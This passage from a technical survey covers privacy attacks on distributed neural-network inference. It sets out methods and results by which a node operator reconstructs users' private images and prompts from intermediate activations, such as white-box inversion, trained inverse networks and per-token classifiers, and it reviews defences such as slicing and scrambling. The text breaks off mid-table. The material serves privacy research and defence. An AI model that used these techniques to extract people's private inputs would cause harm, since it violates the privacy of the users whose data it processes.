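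However, a node can combine slices from successive layers to learn more about the input. P has received x₁ = 2 and h₃ = 3. P's operator knows from its own weights that x₁ contributed 2 to h₃, so x₂ must have contributed 1. If the operator also knows that x₂ has a weight of 1 in h₃, as they would with a public model, they can recover x₂ and so have the whole private input. Without that weight, they know only the product of the weight and x₂.

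Some systems return only part of the total for other reasons, such as reducing traffic. Lamprecht and colleagues trained language models in which devices add up only some of the channels at each merge and keep their own results for the rest private. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this halved the communication with no significant loss of accuracy. No device receives another device's private channels, but later layers mix information from those channels into the shared ones, which every device receives.

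A delay offers much less. De Reynal studied a method in which each device carries on with its own result and receives the others' one step later, a step being either the attention or the feed-forward part of a block. If S is the sum of all devices' contributions up to the previous step and o is the device's own latest result, the device has

X = S + o

At any moment, a node lacks only what the other devices added in the latest step. Its data from earlier steps is complete, so the delay does little to hide the activations from a node that keeps a record.

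### The three cuts compared

Input tiling avoids most merges. Hadidi and colleagues note that a node can run several convolutional layers on its region before merging, but each extra layer widens the margin of surrounding pixels it needs. Ten layers of 3 by 3 filters need a margin of ten pixels on every side, or more if some layers shrink the image. A dense layer at the end needs the results from all the tiles, so the device that runs it sees the whole activation at that point.

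The table covers the case where the source device runs no layers. It shows across-the-layer splitting twice because the result depends heavily on what happens after the merge.

| What one node sees | Layer-wise splitting | Across the layer, full activation returned to all | Across the layer, source merges and sends slices | Input tiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private input | all of it at the first node, none at the others | all of it at every node | a slice | one region and its margin |
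| Activations | complete, for the node's own layers and the one before | complete after every merge | a slice at every layer | one region at every tiled layer |
| Prediction | only at the last node | at every node, if the final merge also goes to all | a partial contribution | only at the device that joins the tiles and runs the last layers |
| Parameters | all of a few layers | a slice of every layer | a slice of every layer | all of the tiled layers |

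## Reconstructing the input from a whole layer's output

In a layer-wise chain, every node after the first receives a complete activation instead of the input. How well this hides the input depends on how easily the node's operator can work backwards through the layers that produced the activation. *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) was the first systematic study of this problem. In its experiments, a trusted device ran the first layers of a small image classifier and an untrusted server ran the rest. The server computed correctly, but its operator tried to recover each image from the activation the server received.

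### Searching for a matching input

A white-box attacker knows the weights of the earlier layers. This is often realistic, because many owners deploy networks that anyone can download. Write F for all the earlier layers together, x₀ for the private image and a = F(x₀) for the activation the server received. The attacker looks for the image x that minimises

‖F(x) − a‖² + λ·TV(x)

The first term measures how far the guess's activation is from the observed one. The second is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

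TV(x) = Σ (|xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ|² + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ|²)^(β/2)

He and colleagues set β to 1. Natural images contain large smooth areas, so the smoothness term steers the search away from guesses that look like static, and λ sets its weight. After many layers the activation constrains the image less, so the attacker has to rely more on the assumption of smoothness. A follow-up paper by He, Zhang and Lee, *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge-Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems*, used λ = 0 for cuts before the first dense layer and λ = 0.1 for cuts after it.

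Node B's operator can run this search on the toy network with λ = 0. Suppose the first guess is (3, 2). Layer 1 turns it into (3, 2, 5, 1), while the observed activation is (2, 1, 3, 1), so the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 4 + 0 = 6. The gradient of the distance is (6, 6), so lowering either number brings the activations closer. Subtracting one sixth of the gradient gives (2, 1), the true input. Real networks need many more steps. He et al. started from a uniform grey image and took 500 steps for shallow cuts and 5,000 for deep ones.

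### Training a network to reverse the layers

An attacker without the weights can't run this search, but one who can submit images x₁, …, xₘ and record their activations can train an inverse network, g. Training minimises the average error over the pairs:

(1/m) Σ ‖g(F(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖²

The network g doesn't have to resemble F. Once trained, it reconstructs each new image in a single pass, whereas the white-box search has to be rerun for each image.

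A node's operator can make these pairs only if they are also a user, as Petals allows. On a busy server, the operator must also recognise their own query among everyone else's. Luo, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* by matching the number of rows to the number of tokens the operator had sent. In a test with 10,000 queries and 100 sequences arriving in the same period, the lengths collided only 0.2 percent of the time. Adding a short random run of special tokens to the query removed the remaining errors.

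The pairs help only if the operator's queries pass through the same earlier layers as the victim's. This is true of a public volunteer network and of an app that installs identical first layers on every customer's phone. With the app, the operator may also be able to read the weights from their own copy.

He et al. also considered a server operator who can't submit queries but has the later layers and can collect labelled images of the right kind. The operator trains a substitute for the missing layers until the substitute and the real later layers together classify those images correctly, then runs the white-box search on it. This requires every layer from the cut to the output, so a node in the middle of a longer chain can't do it alone.

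### The first results by depth

He and colleagues tested these attacks on two networks. One had two convolutional layers and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The other had six and classified small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. The table gives the SSIM of the reconstructions, which the researchers regarded as unrecognisable below 0.3.

| Attacker | Digits, after layer 1 | Digits, after layer 2 | Photos, after layer 1 | Photos, after layer 4 | Photos, after layer 6 |
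|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the weights | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Submits similar images | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Submits random noise | 0.72 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| No queries, knows the layer structure | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| No queries, doesn't know the structure | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

An attacker who could submit similar images reconstructed inputs about as well as one who knew the weights, except after the second layer of the digit network, where it did clearly better. The white-box search assumes only that images are smooth, while an inverse network can learn what digits look like. In these tests, keeping the earlier weights secret gave almost no protection against a node that could submit suitable images, but much more against one that could make no queries.

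Reconstructions got worse at deeper layers in nearly every row. After the sixth layer of the photo network, only an attacker who had the original training images stayed above the threshold, at 0.31. In a separate test of the query-free attack on the digit network, reconstruction quality fell sharply at the first dense layer. He et al. explain that a convolutional layer combines only nearby values, while a dense layer combines all of them and usually has far fewer outputs than inputs. They advise keeping at least one dense layer on the trusted device, which adds to that device's work.

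### Borrowing from an image generator

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Features Reveal*, attacked much larger networks with FIA-Flow, a black-box method that starts with more knowledge of what photographs look like. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short code and expand the code again. The attack has three steps:

1. A trained module converts the stolen activation into an approximate code for the image.
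2. A second module, adapted from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, corrects the code so that it resembles the codes of real photographs.
3. The autoencoder's decoder expands the corrected code into an image.

The operator needs 4,096 pairs of images and activations to train the two modules. The images came from the ImageNet training set and make up less than a third of a percent of it.

The next table gives three measures for 1,000 test images. PSNR, in decibels, compares the images pixel by pixel, and a higher value means a closer match. "Correct class" is the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigned to the original's true class. "Same object" is the share in which a vision-language model, gpt-4o-mini, identified the same main object as in the original.

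| Network and cut | PSNR | Correct class | Same object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, stage 1 of 4 | 30.0 | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, stage 2 | 29.7 | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| ResNet-50, stage 3 | 26.3 | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-50, stage 4 | 20.3 | 36.8% | 18.0% |
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 20.6 | 28.8% | 16.6% |
| Swin-B, stage 2 | 27.3 | 70.6% | 63.2% |
| YOLO11n, module 8 | 20.9 | 23.6% | 23.9% |
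| DINOv2-B, last block | 20.1 | 42.8% | 30.4% |

In ResNet-50, moving the cut from the first stage to the third barely reduced the share of correct classes. Most of the drop came in the last stage. Limiting the number of queries wouldn't have helped much there either, because with only 128 training pairs the attack still got the class right for 27.7 percent of images.

The most realistic reconstructions aren't always the most accurate. At stage 4, the first module alone scored 20.4 on PSNR and got 4.4 percent of classes right. Adding the generator raised the latter to 36.8 percent but left PSNR almost unchanged. Running the generator for ten steps instead of one lowered PSNR to 19.2 but raised the same-object share from 18.0 to 38.3 percent. The generator made images more recognisable without making their pixels more accurate, so it was probably filling in some detail from its training, and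 an operator could correctly learn that a picture shows a person but see the wrong face.

### Where image networks start to resist

Counting layers is a poor way to choose where to split a network safely. In *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained inverse networks at many depths of several image classifiers. They found that reconstructions usually looked accurate when the mean squared error, the average squared difference between pixel values, was below 0.02.

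IR-152 is a residual network, so each block adds its result to its input and much of the earlier content carries over. Its reconstruction error stayed below 0.02 through block 48, then rose sharply at block 49. VGG19 has no such additions, and its error was already 0.066 at block 30 and 0.137 at block 39. A small vision transformer never became resistant to reconstruction, even at its sixth and last layer.

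Liu and colleagues attribute the resistance of later layers to a change in what the activation represents. In earlier layers it describes an individual picture, but in later layers it is nearly the same for pictures of the same class, because the network only has to predict the class. The size of the activation doesn't explain the differences between layers, since VGG19's activation at blocks 30 and 39 has 32,768 numbers, more than twice the 12,288 in the 64 by 64 colour picture.

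The researchers measure this with the mean squared distance between the activations zᵢ of the N_c pictures in class c and their average, μ_c:

R_c² = (1/N_c) Σ ‖zᵢ − μ_c‖²

If R_c² is small, the activation reveals little about which picture of the class produced it. This leads to a lower bound on the uncertainty that remains about the input X once someone has seen the activation Z:

H(X | Z) ≥ H(X) − (D/2)·ln(2πe·R_c²/D) − H(Y) − κ

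Here D is the number of values in the activation, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class, κ is a correction for rounding, and R_c² is taken from the most spread-out class. An engineer can calculate R_c² for each layer from ordinary activations, without running an attack, and look for the layer where it shrinks.

That point also depends on the images. On simple images of handwritten Japanese characters, VGG19's activations became hard to invert only around block 43. When the attacker trained the inverse network on Western digits, it reconstructed deep activations of those characters as shapes like the digit 0. The inverse network was reproducing patterns from its training data, as FIA-Flow's generator probably does.

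To check that the resistance wasn't due to a weak attack, Liu and colleagues added attention layers to the inverse network and enriched the activations it received. Together these changes reduced the error at block 40 of IR-152 by about a third, from 0.018 to 0.012, but at block 50 by only 14 percent, from 0.057 to 0.049. The deeper split resisted the improved attack better, though someone may still find a stronger one.

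### A limit on every attacker

Mathematics can sometimes rule out a stronger attack. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, derived a minimum error for any attacker, including one who knows the weights and the distribution of inputs. For layers that add no noise, the bound on the average error per input number is

E‖x̂ − x‖²/d ≥ (1/d)·Tr((UᵀSU)⁻¹)

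Here x̂ is the attacker's reconstruction and d is the number of values in the input. The columns of U are the directions in which any input can change without affecting the activation. The matrix S measures how tightly the distribution of inputs constrains each direction, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Suppose an input consists of two independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a layer passes on only the first. The bound is (1/2) × 1 = 0.5. The best attacker copies the first number and guesses 0 for the second, which gives an average squared error of 0.5. If the second number instead has a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound falls to 0.005, because discarding a number gives little protection when the attacker can guess it accurately without seeing it.

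The bound is zero, and so guarantees nothing, unless some direction is lost for every input. It is zero for layer 1 of the toy network, because each input number affects the activation for at least some inputs. Hwang and colleagues also had to add a little noise to their test images to satisfy the proof's conditions, so the bound doesn't apply directly to ordinary photographs.

### Reading prompts from a language model's activations

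The fullest test of a single node on text is the 2025 study by Luo and colleagues. They built a local version of Petals and gave the attacker one server and one client. The attacker followed the protocol, knew nothing about the parts of the model held by others, and tried to read other users' prompts from the rows of activations that reached the server. They tested four models, Phi-3.5, Llama 3.2, GPT-2 and BERT, the largest of which has 3.8 billion parameters.

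The attack relies on the pattern in the "dog" and "cat" test, where each row mostly reflected its own token. If tᵢ is the token at position i and eᵢ is its row, Luo and colleagues write

eᵢ = g(tᵢ) + ε(t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where g(tᵢ) is the part due to the token itself and ε, the part due to the tokens before it, is much smaller. They plotted rows from many Wikipedia sentences after layers 6 and 16 of Llama 3.2. All the rows for "the" formed one cluster, wherever the word appeared and whatever preceded it, and "and", "one" and "which" formed others.

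The residual stream is a likely reason. Each block only adds to it, so the token's original vector is still part of the sum in later layers.

Because of this pattern, the attacker can use a small network to predict the token for each row separately, without reconstructing whole sentences. A mistake on one token doesn't affect the others, and long prompts are no harder per token than short ones. About 200 examples of each token were enough to train the network well.

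Luo and colleagues tested three attackers. The query counts in the table are for Phi-3.5, and the costs are what the GPT-4o service would have charged for the same number of tokens at the time. Petals sets no limit on queries.

| Attacker | Tokens submitted | Cost | Share of tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has text similar to the victims' | 2.4 million | $6 | over 90% at every depth tested |
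| Has only a different kind of text | 73 million | $183 | mostly over 90%, but 81–98% for prompts with personal details |
| Has no text and few queries | 32,064 to 513,024 | $0.08 to $1.28 | 87–100% at layer 2, 13–48% after the last layer |

The second attacker has trouble recovering tokens that are missing from its training data. A network trained on Wikipedia recovered 98 percent of tokens in other Wikipedia text from layer 32 of GPT-2, but only 61 percent in a set of questions, because about a quarter of the tokens in the questions had never appeared in its training data. The attacker therefore put each missing token at the end of 256 random sequences and submitted those too. It hardly mattered that the sequences were nonsense, because the preceding tokens have so little effect on the last token's row.

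This attacker recovered exact personal details from the activation after Llama 3.2's last layer: a full name in one prompt and a date in another. Two older methods that generate whole sentences recovered the general topic of those prompts but not the name or the date.

The third attacker may be limited to as few as one query per token in the vocabulary. The attack first labels only the rows that are clearly closest to one known example, then uses them as extra training data for a classifier. A public language model fills each remaining gap by picking the most plausible of five candidates.

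According to the study's summary, this attacker's accuracy was above 50 percent in most cases, but it was much lower in later layers. With the fewest queries and Wikipedia text, the attack recovered 87 percent of tokens at layer 2 of Llama 3.2, 51 percent at layer 10 and 13 percent after the last layer. Using sixteen times as many queries raised accuracy after the last layer to 33 percent. The clusters spread out and overlap in later layers, so one or two examples no longer show where a cluster ends.

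These percentages count only exact matches, so "The" in place of "the" counts as an error. At layer 20 of GPT-2, where the third attacker recovered 53 percent of tokens, a question about the word "Slavs" in Yugoslavia's national anthem was still easy to recognise. After the last layer, with the smallest budget, the reconstructed text was mostly nonsense.

### Pictures inside prompts

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text. They cut each picture into patches, convert the patches into rows and place them in the same sequence as the words. In the 2026 image study, Luo and colleagues tested whether a server in the chain could recover the pictures given to four such models: Gemma 3, Phi 4 Multimodal, Qwen 2.5 VL and Llama 4 Scout.

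The operator first has to find the rows that belong to the picture. The models mark its start and end with special tokens, whose rows hardly change from one prompt to another. The operator compared the victim's rows with those from their own query. This found all the picture rows at every layer tested in three of the models, and 92 to 93 percent of them in the last layer of Llama 4 Scout.

Next, the researchers masked one patch of a picture and found that the activation changed mostly in the row at the same position. A small network could therefore reconstruct each patch from its row, and a second stage could join the patches and smooth the result. Training one network on all the rows together would have been much harder, because Phi 4 Multimodal produces 545 rows of 3,072 numbers for a 128 by 128 picture, about 1.7 million numbers in all.

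The number of rows had the largest effect on reconstruction quality. Enlarging the same small photographs before giving them to Qwen 2.5 VL increased the number of rows per picture from 4 to 324. This added no information to the pictures, but it reduced the average pixel error at layer 28 from 0.142 to 0.083. Larger models also leaked more. At layer 9 of Gemma 3, the error on another set of photographs was 0.072 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.049 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

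Reconstructions from deeper layers had less fine detail. On those photographs, the error for the smaller Gemma model rose from 0.072 at layer 9 to 0.112 after the last layer. A second attack used the rows to guide an image generator. At every layer, it produced a picture with content similar to the original's, but usually with the wrong shapes and arrangement.

### Why depth helps less for text

An image classifier can discard most of a picture as it computes a class label. Its activations also tend to shrink, and IR-152 became resistant to reconstruction at the block where its feature maps went from 8 by 8 to 4 by 4. A language model keeps one row of constant width per token through every block. The vision transformer tested by Liu and colleagues also kept all its patch rows, and its input pictures stayed recoverable throughout. Liu and colleagues suggest that text transformers may behave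 the same way, though they tested none.

Text is also easier to recover exactly because it consists of separate tokens. Phi-3.5 has a vocabulary of 32,064 tokens, so identifying one takes about 15 bits, and the attacker has a row of 3,072 numbers to work from. A 64 by 64 colour picture takes up to 98,304 bits at 8 bits per colour channel. A small error in estimating a row doesn't change which token it points to as long as the clusters don't overlap, but a small error in estimating a picture leaves it blurred. This would explain why pixel detail fades in the later layers of Gemma 3 even though each patch keeps its own row.

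An operator who knows the weights of the earlier blocks may be able to reconstruct the prompt without any training. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost always give different activations, and each row of activations depends only on its own token and the ones before it. The operator can therefore run every token in the vocabulary through the earlier blocks, keep the one whose row best matches the first row received, and then do the same for each later row. With Phi-3.5's vocabulary of 32,064 tokens, recovering a 100-token prompt this way would take at most about 3.2 million trials, whereas testing whole prompts would mean 32,064¹⁰⁰ combinations. Splitting the network at a later block makes each trial slower but doesn't increase the number of trials.

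Depth makes the attack harder for an attacker who has to train on queries, as the third attacker's results show, but this may not hold in bigger models. Luo and colleagues found the same clusters in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They didn't attack it, but they expect their methods to work because each layer of a deeper model changes the rows less.

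## Reconstructing the input from a slice of each layer

Across-the-layer splitting can prevent any node from seeing the complete activation, as long as each node receives only a slice after a merge. How well a slice hides the input depends partly on how redundant the activation is. Layer 1 of the toy network turns two numbers into four, and an operator who knows the weights can recover the input from two of those four.

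The early layers of image networks produce more numbers than they take in, so a slice of their output may be enough to reconstruct the input image.

### Inverting a few feature maps

*DistPrivacy* reports early measurements of this risk. The experimenters trained inverse networks to rebuild pictures from only some of a layer's feature maps, using MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, CelebA faces and Stanford Cars. The attacker didn't know the earlier layers' weights. However, Baccour and colleagues, who report the same results, explain that the attacker did have access to the original training pictures or similar ones.

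The table gives the average SSIM for the three collections of colour pictures. The columns show how many maps the attacker received.

| Pictures and convolutional layer | All maps | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, layer 1 (64 maps) | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Faces, layer 4 (128 maps) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Faces, layer 8 (256 maps) | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
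| Faces, layer 12 (512 maps) | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cars, layer 1 (64 maps) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Cars, layer 4 (128 maps) | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Cars, layer 7 (256 maps) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Cars, layer 10 (512 maps) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, layer 1 (64 maps) | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
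| CIFAR-10, layer 4 (128 maps) | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, layer 6 (128 maps) | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The first row is the best evidence for slicing. According to *DistPrivacy*, faces rebuilt from 32 or 16 first-layer maps were noisy but still distinguishable, while eight maps were too few to recover the face. Cars were much harder to hide, since eight first-layer maps still gave an SSIM of 0.88 and the reconstruction failed only at two maps. Baccour and colleagues therefore advise keeping the early layers of the car network on the source device or giving each helper two maps, which would take 32 helpers for a 64-map layer.

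Slicing adds little protection in the deepest layers of the face and car networks, because most of the detail that the attack could recover is already lost by then. After layer 8 of the face network, cutting the number of feature maps from 256 to two lowered SSIM only from 0.56 to 0.45.

A small slice of a later layer can reveal more than a slice with the same number of maps from the first layer, because each later map is computed from all the maps in the layer before it. With eight face maps, the attack scored 0.27 after layer 1 but 0.59 after layer 4. A helper with eight maps at every layer can attack whichever layer works best, so 0.59 is the relevant score. Limiting each helper to two maps would require 64 helpers, and the attack still scored 0.40 with two maps after layer 4, above the 0.3 that He and colleagues treated as the limit of recognisability.

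*DistPrivacy* also stops slicing at the first dense layer, which it assigns to a single device. That device receives every feature map from the last convolutional layer. In the digit network, the input can be reconstructed with an SSIM of 0.73 from all eight of these maps, compared with 0 from four. If 0.73 is too high for the user, the source device has to run the first dense layer itself.

### Low scores from weak attacks

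Some of these scores reflect a poor attack more than a lack of information. After layer 12 of the face network, the inverse network scored 0.26 with all 512 maps and 0.39 with 256. An attacker with 512 maps could discard half of them, so the best attack on 512 can't be worse than the best attack on 256.

The lowest scores are also suspicious. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) trained a decoder on inputs that contained no information about the pictures. The decoder could learn only what a typical picture looks like, yet it reached an SSIM of 0.28 on faces. Those faces came from a different collection, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 0.30 at layer 12 may be little more than the score of an average face. It also suggests that an average face would have scored higher than the 0.09 the attacker got using four first-layer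 maps.

The size of the slices also suggests that the input can be recovered. Each face picture is 128 by 128 pixels in colour, or 49,152 numbers. Each first-layer map has 16,384 numbers, so eight maps have 131,072, more than twice as many as the picture. ReLU replaces some of these with zeros and different filters may measure much the same thing, so this count doesn't prove that recovery is possible. The attacker in these tests didn't know the first layer's weights, but one who did could search for a picture that produces maps matching those eight.

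The helpers may also see more than the attacker did in the tests. In the design of Baccour and colleagues, each helper applies its filters to the maps it holds and sends partial sums to the helpers that will hold the next layer's maps. If eight helpers share a layer of 64 maps equally, each receives eight grids of partial sums from each of the other seven and computes eight more itself, for a total of 64. With 16 helpers and four maps each, the total is still 64. Adding the partial sums together loses some of the information they contain separately, and node P used a contribution of this kind to find x₂ in the toy network. The inverse networks used only finished maps from a single layer, so their scores don't cover an operator who keeps the partial sums or combines slices from several layers.

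### Tapping one link

Mehrafrooz and colleagues tested all three cuts with the same kind of attack. They divided three image classifiers, LeNet-5, MobileNet and ResNet-50, among four devices. The attacker submitted 40,000 ImageNet pictures, tapped one link, and used the pictures and the intercepted data to train a decoder to rebuild other users' pictures. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the classifier gave the rebuilt picture the same class as the original.

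Layer-wise splitting was the most exposed and input tiling the least, with across-the-layer splitting in between. The group also ran MobileNet on two, four and eight devices. Adding devices made the attack less successful against tiling and across-the-layer splitting, because each link carried a smaller part of the data. It made no difference to layer-wise splitting, where the tapped link still carried the complete activation.

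The ranking applies to someone who taps one link. Under output splitting, a node's operator receives the whole activation, even if it arrives over several links, so across-the-layer splitting doesn't have that advantage against the operator.

The success measure depends on the number of classes as well as on picture quality. The attack worked less well on a collection with 102 kinds of flower than on CIFAR-10, and Mehrafrooz and colleagues explain that small errors are more likely to change the predicted class when there are more classes. A random guess among ten equally common classes would be right a tenth of the time.

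Image size also affected how well the attack worked. On CIFAR-10 pictures, it worked better against MobileNet and ResNet-50, which received them enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, than against LeNet-5, which received them at 32 by 32. Enlarging a picture repeats its existing detail without adding any. The original picture has 3,072 numbers, while a quarter of MobileNet's layer-2 activation has 100,352. A small part of the activation can therefore be more than large enough to encode the picture.

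Tiling did well partly because the decoder was weak. For MobileNet, the attacker received a 112 by 112 quarter of the picture, enlarged it to 224 by 224 and passed it through two small convolutional layers with 864 weights in total. Each output pixel depended on a 5 by 5 patch of the enlarged quarter, so the decoder could not fill in the other three quarters. An image generator might have guessed them plausibly.

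The attacker also already had the exact pixels of one quarter of the private picture. The attacker can see any face or number plate in that quarter without reconstructing anything. A device's operator would also have the whole model.

### Servers that never exchange activations

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Split to Share*, designed PrivDFS so that the servers don't need to exchange or merge activations among themselves. The user's device runs one convolutional layer, scrambles its output and divides it into shares, usually three. Each server runs its own ResNet-18 on one share and returns a partial result. A small network on the user's device combines these results into a prediction. PrivDFS can't divide an existing network, because all these parts have to be trained together.

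The scrambling has six steps:

1. A convolution blurs each map locally.
2. A second convolution mixes the channels.
3. The device adds random noise, scaled to the activation.
4. It rearranges the channels.
5. It cuts the maps into patches and moves them around across channels.
6. It mixes a little of each share into the others, so that the combined result stays accurate.

The researchers attacked one share with a diffusion model, an image generator that refines noise into a picture step by step. The attacker knew the server's part of the network but not the user's, and could collect pictures paired with their shares. In the first test, the attacker trained on pictures similar to the victims', using Tiny ImageNet to attack CIFAR-10 and another set of faces to attack CelebA.

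| What one server receives | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 SSIM | CelebA accuracy | CelebA SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 96.8% | 0.952 | 91.3% | 0.840 |
| A third of the channels, unscrambled | 94.3% | 0.888 | 91.3% | 0.710 |
| One of three PrivDFS shares | 92.5% | 0.432 | 90.8% | 0.129 |

The middle row tests slicing alone, which hid little even though the attacker had only a third of the channels. In *DistPrivacy*, an attacker with half of the first-layer maps and more suitable training pictures reached an SSIM of only 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The networks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the other signs that the 2020 attack was weak.

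PrivDFS did much better, mainly because it moves patches, which breaks up the layout of the picture. Removing that step raised SSIM on CIFAR-10 from 0.432 to 0.909, slightly above the score for plain slicing, while removing any other single step raised it to at most 0.496. With this protection, the share of CIFAR-10 pictures that the system misclassified rose from 3.2 to 7.5 percent.

The alternative is for the user's device to run many more layers before sending anything. Liu, Wen and colleagues found that layer-wise splitting needed about 207 million operations on the user's device to bring SSIM on CIFAR-10 down to 0.479, while PrivDFS needed about 3 million.

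### Attackers who adapt to the scrambling

A second attacker trained on pictures from the same collection as the victims'. This raised SSIM slightly, to 0.472 on CIFAR-10 and 0.159 on CelebA. In response, the researchers trained the system against an attacker. They alternately trained a diffusion model to invert each share and adjusted the system to make that model fail. The system minimises

L = L_task + λ·(1/N) Σ [SSIM(x, x̃ᵢ) − MSE(x, x̃ᵢ)]

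Here L_task measures prediction errors, N is the number of shares, x̃ᵢ is the picture rebuilt from share i, and MSE is the mean squared error. A larger λ gives more weight to privacy. This training lowered SSIM to 0.268 on CIFAR-10 and 0.111 on CelebA, and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The test again used a diffusion model as the attacker, so the result is weaker evidence of protection against other kinds of attack.

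The third attacker had all the training pictures. Liu, Wen and colleagues defended against this attacker by giving users different secret keys, which determine how the device mixes channels and moves patches. A model that the attacker had trained on one key reached an SSIM of 0.77 against a victim with that key and 0.19 against a victim with another.

The 0.77 shows that a share can contain enough information for a good reconstruction. The user is protected in this case because the attacker hasn't learned to undo the user's particular scrambling. The number of keys is also small because the network has to work with all of them, and accuracy on ResNet-18 servers fell from 91.1 percent with two keys to 85.0 percent with 16. An attacker who could collect examples under all 16 keys could train 16 models and try each one.

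### How little an attacker may need

The share of an activation's values that a node receives is a poor measure of privacy. Hoefler and colleagues studied a system that saves bandwidth by sending a server only the largest 5 percent of the values, with their positions. On small photographs, the SSIM of a trained decoder's reconstructions fell from 0.559 with the complete activation to 0.435 with the 5 percent. On faces, it fell from 0.840 to 0.754.

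Most of the information was in the positions. When the researchers erased the values and sent only the list of positions, SSIM on faces was 0.751. When they kept the values but moved them to random positions, SSIM dropped to 0.290, about the same as for the decoder that received no information about the picture.

A node in an across-the-layer system doesn't receive the largest values from the whole activation, so these results don't show that 5 percent of the feature maps would be enough to reconstruct the input. But a node that holds complete maps has the position of every value in them.

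Hoefler and colleagues also tested whether reconstructions identify people. They compared each reconstructed face with a gallery of 211 people that included a different photograph of the same person. Reconstructions from positions alone matched the right person on the first guess 24.5 percent of the time, against about 0.5 percent by chance. The rate was still 20.8 percent with a decoder trained without any images of the 211 people.

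SSIM can also overstate how recognisable a rebuilt face is. When the researchers shuffled blocks of positions, the rebuilt faces had an SSIM of 0.501 but matched the right person only 1.1 percent of the time. The face scores in *DistPrivacy* and the PrivDFS tests therefore can't show whether an operator could recognise someone. A system with a low average score may also still expose a few people clearly.

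The choice of attack made the largest difference. On the faces, a white-box search that knew all the weights reached an SSIM of only 0.076 from the positions, while the trained decoder reached 0.751. The search compared lists of positions poorly. On the small photographs, even a decoder trained on 100 pictures outperformed the search. Someone who tested only with the white-box search would have wrongly concluded that the positions were safe to send.

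### Dividing a prompt by token

A language model's activation has one row per token, so a system can also divide it by rows. This is closer to tiling a picture than to splitting a layer's weights, because every node holds the full model. *Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for models with public weights. The system assumes honest-but-curious nodes that don't share what they see.

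The design is meant to stop the token-by-token search that an operator can run when the weights are public. In *Hidden No More* (2025), the same group used this attack to recover prompts almost perfectly from complete activations of several models. Reordering the rows or adding noise didn't stop it.

A node can do most of a transformer block's work on its own rows without seeing the others, but attention needs all of them. Cascade handles it in three steps:

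1. Each compute node calculates queries, keys and values for its own rows. Attention uses the queries and keys to decide how much each token draws on the others' values.
2. For each pair of compute nodes i and j, an attention node takes the queries from i and the keys and values from j, and computes a partial result uᵢⱼ.
3. Compute node i combines the partial results and finishes the block for its own rows.

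The combination is a weighted average:

uᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼuᵢⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(mᵢⱼ − mᵢ)·eᵢⱼ

Here mᵢⱼ is the largest attention score in part j, eᵢⱼ is the sum of exp(score − mᵢⱼ) over that part, and mᵢ is the largest score over all parts. The result is the same as in ordinary attention.

In one arrangement for a ten-token prompt, the first compute node receives rows 1, 2, 7 and 8. Its operator can identify those four tokens by looking up the rows in the public embedding table. To find tokens 3 to 6, the operator can use a later layer's version of row 7, which also depends on the tokens before it, but would have to try combinations of tokens until one produced the same row.

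In a blog post also called *Cascade*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues count up to 256,000⁵ (about 10²⁷) trials for this gap with Gemma 2's vocabulary. At a nanosecond each, these would take more than 30 billion years. But the operator already knows token 7, so only four tokens are unknown, and the roughly 4 × 10²¹ trials would take about 136,000 years.

Using a language model to narrow each unknown token to a few likely candidates could shorten the search much further. If the right token were always among the 100 most likely, four unknown tokens would take at most 100 million trials. Wider gaps would still leave too many combinations to try. With eight compute nodes and runs of eight tokens, 56 unknown tokens separate one run from the next, and even ten candidates for each would give 10⁵⁶ combinations.

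The researchers also fine-tuned a language model to fill the gaps from the rows after the first layer. The table gives its ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much of the original text the reconstruction contains in the right order. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Length of each run | 4 compute nodes | 8 compute nodes | 12 compute nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
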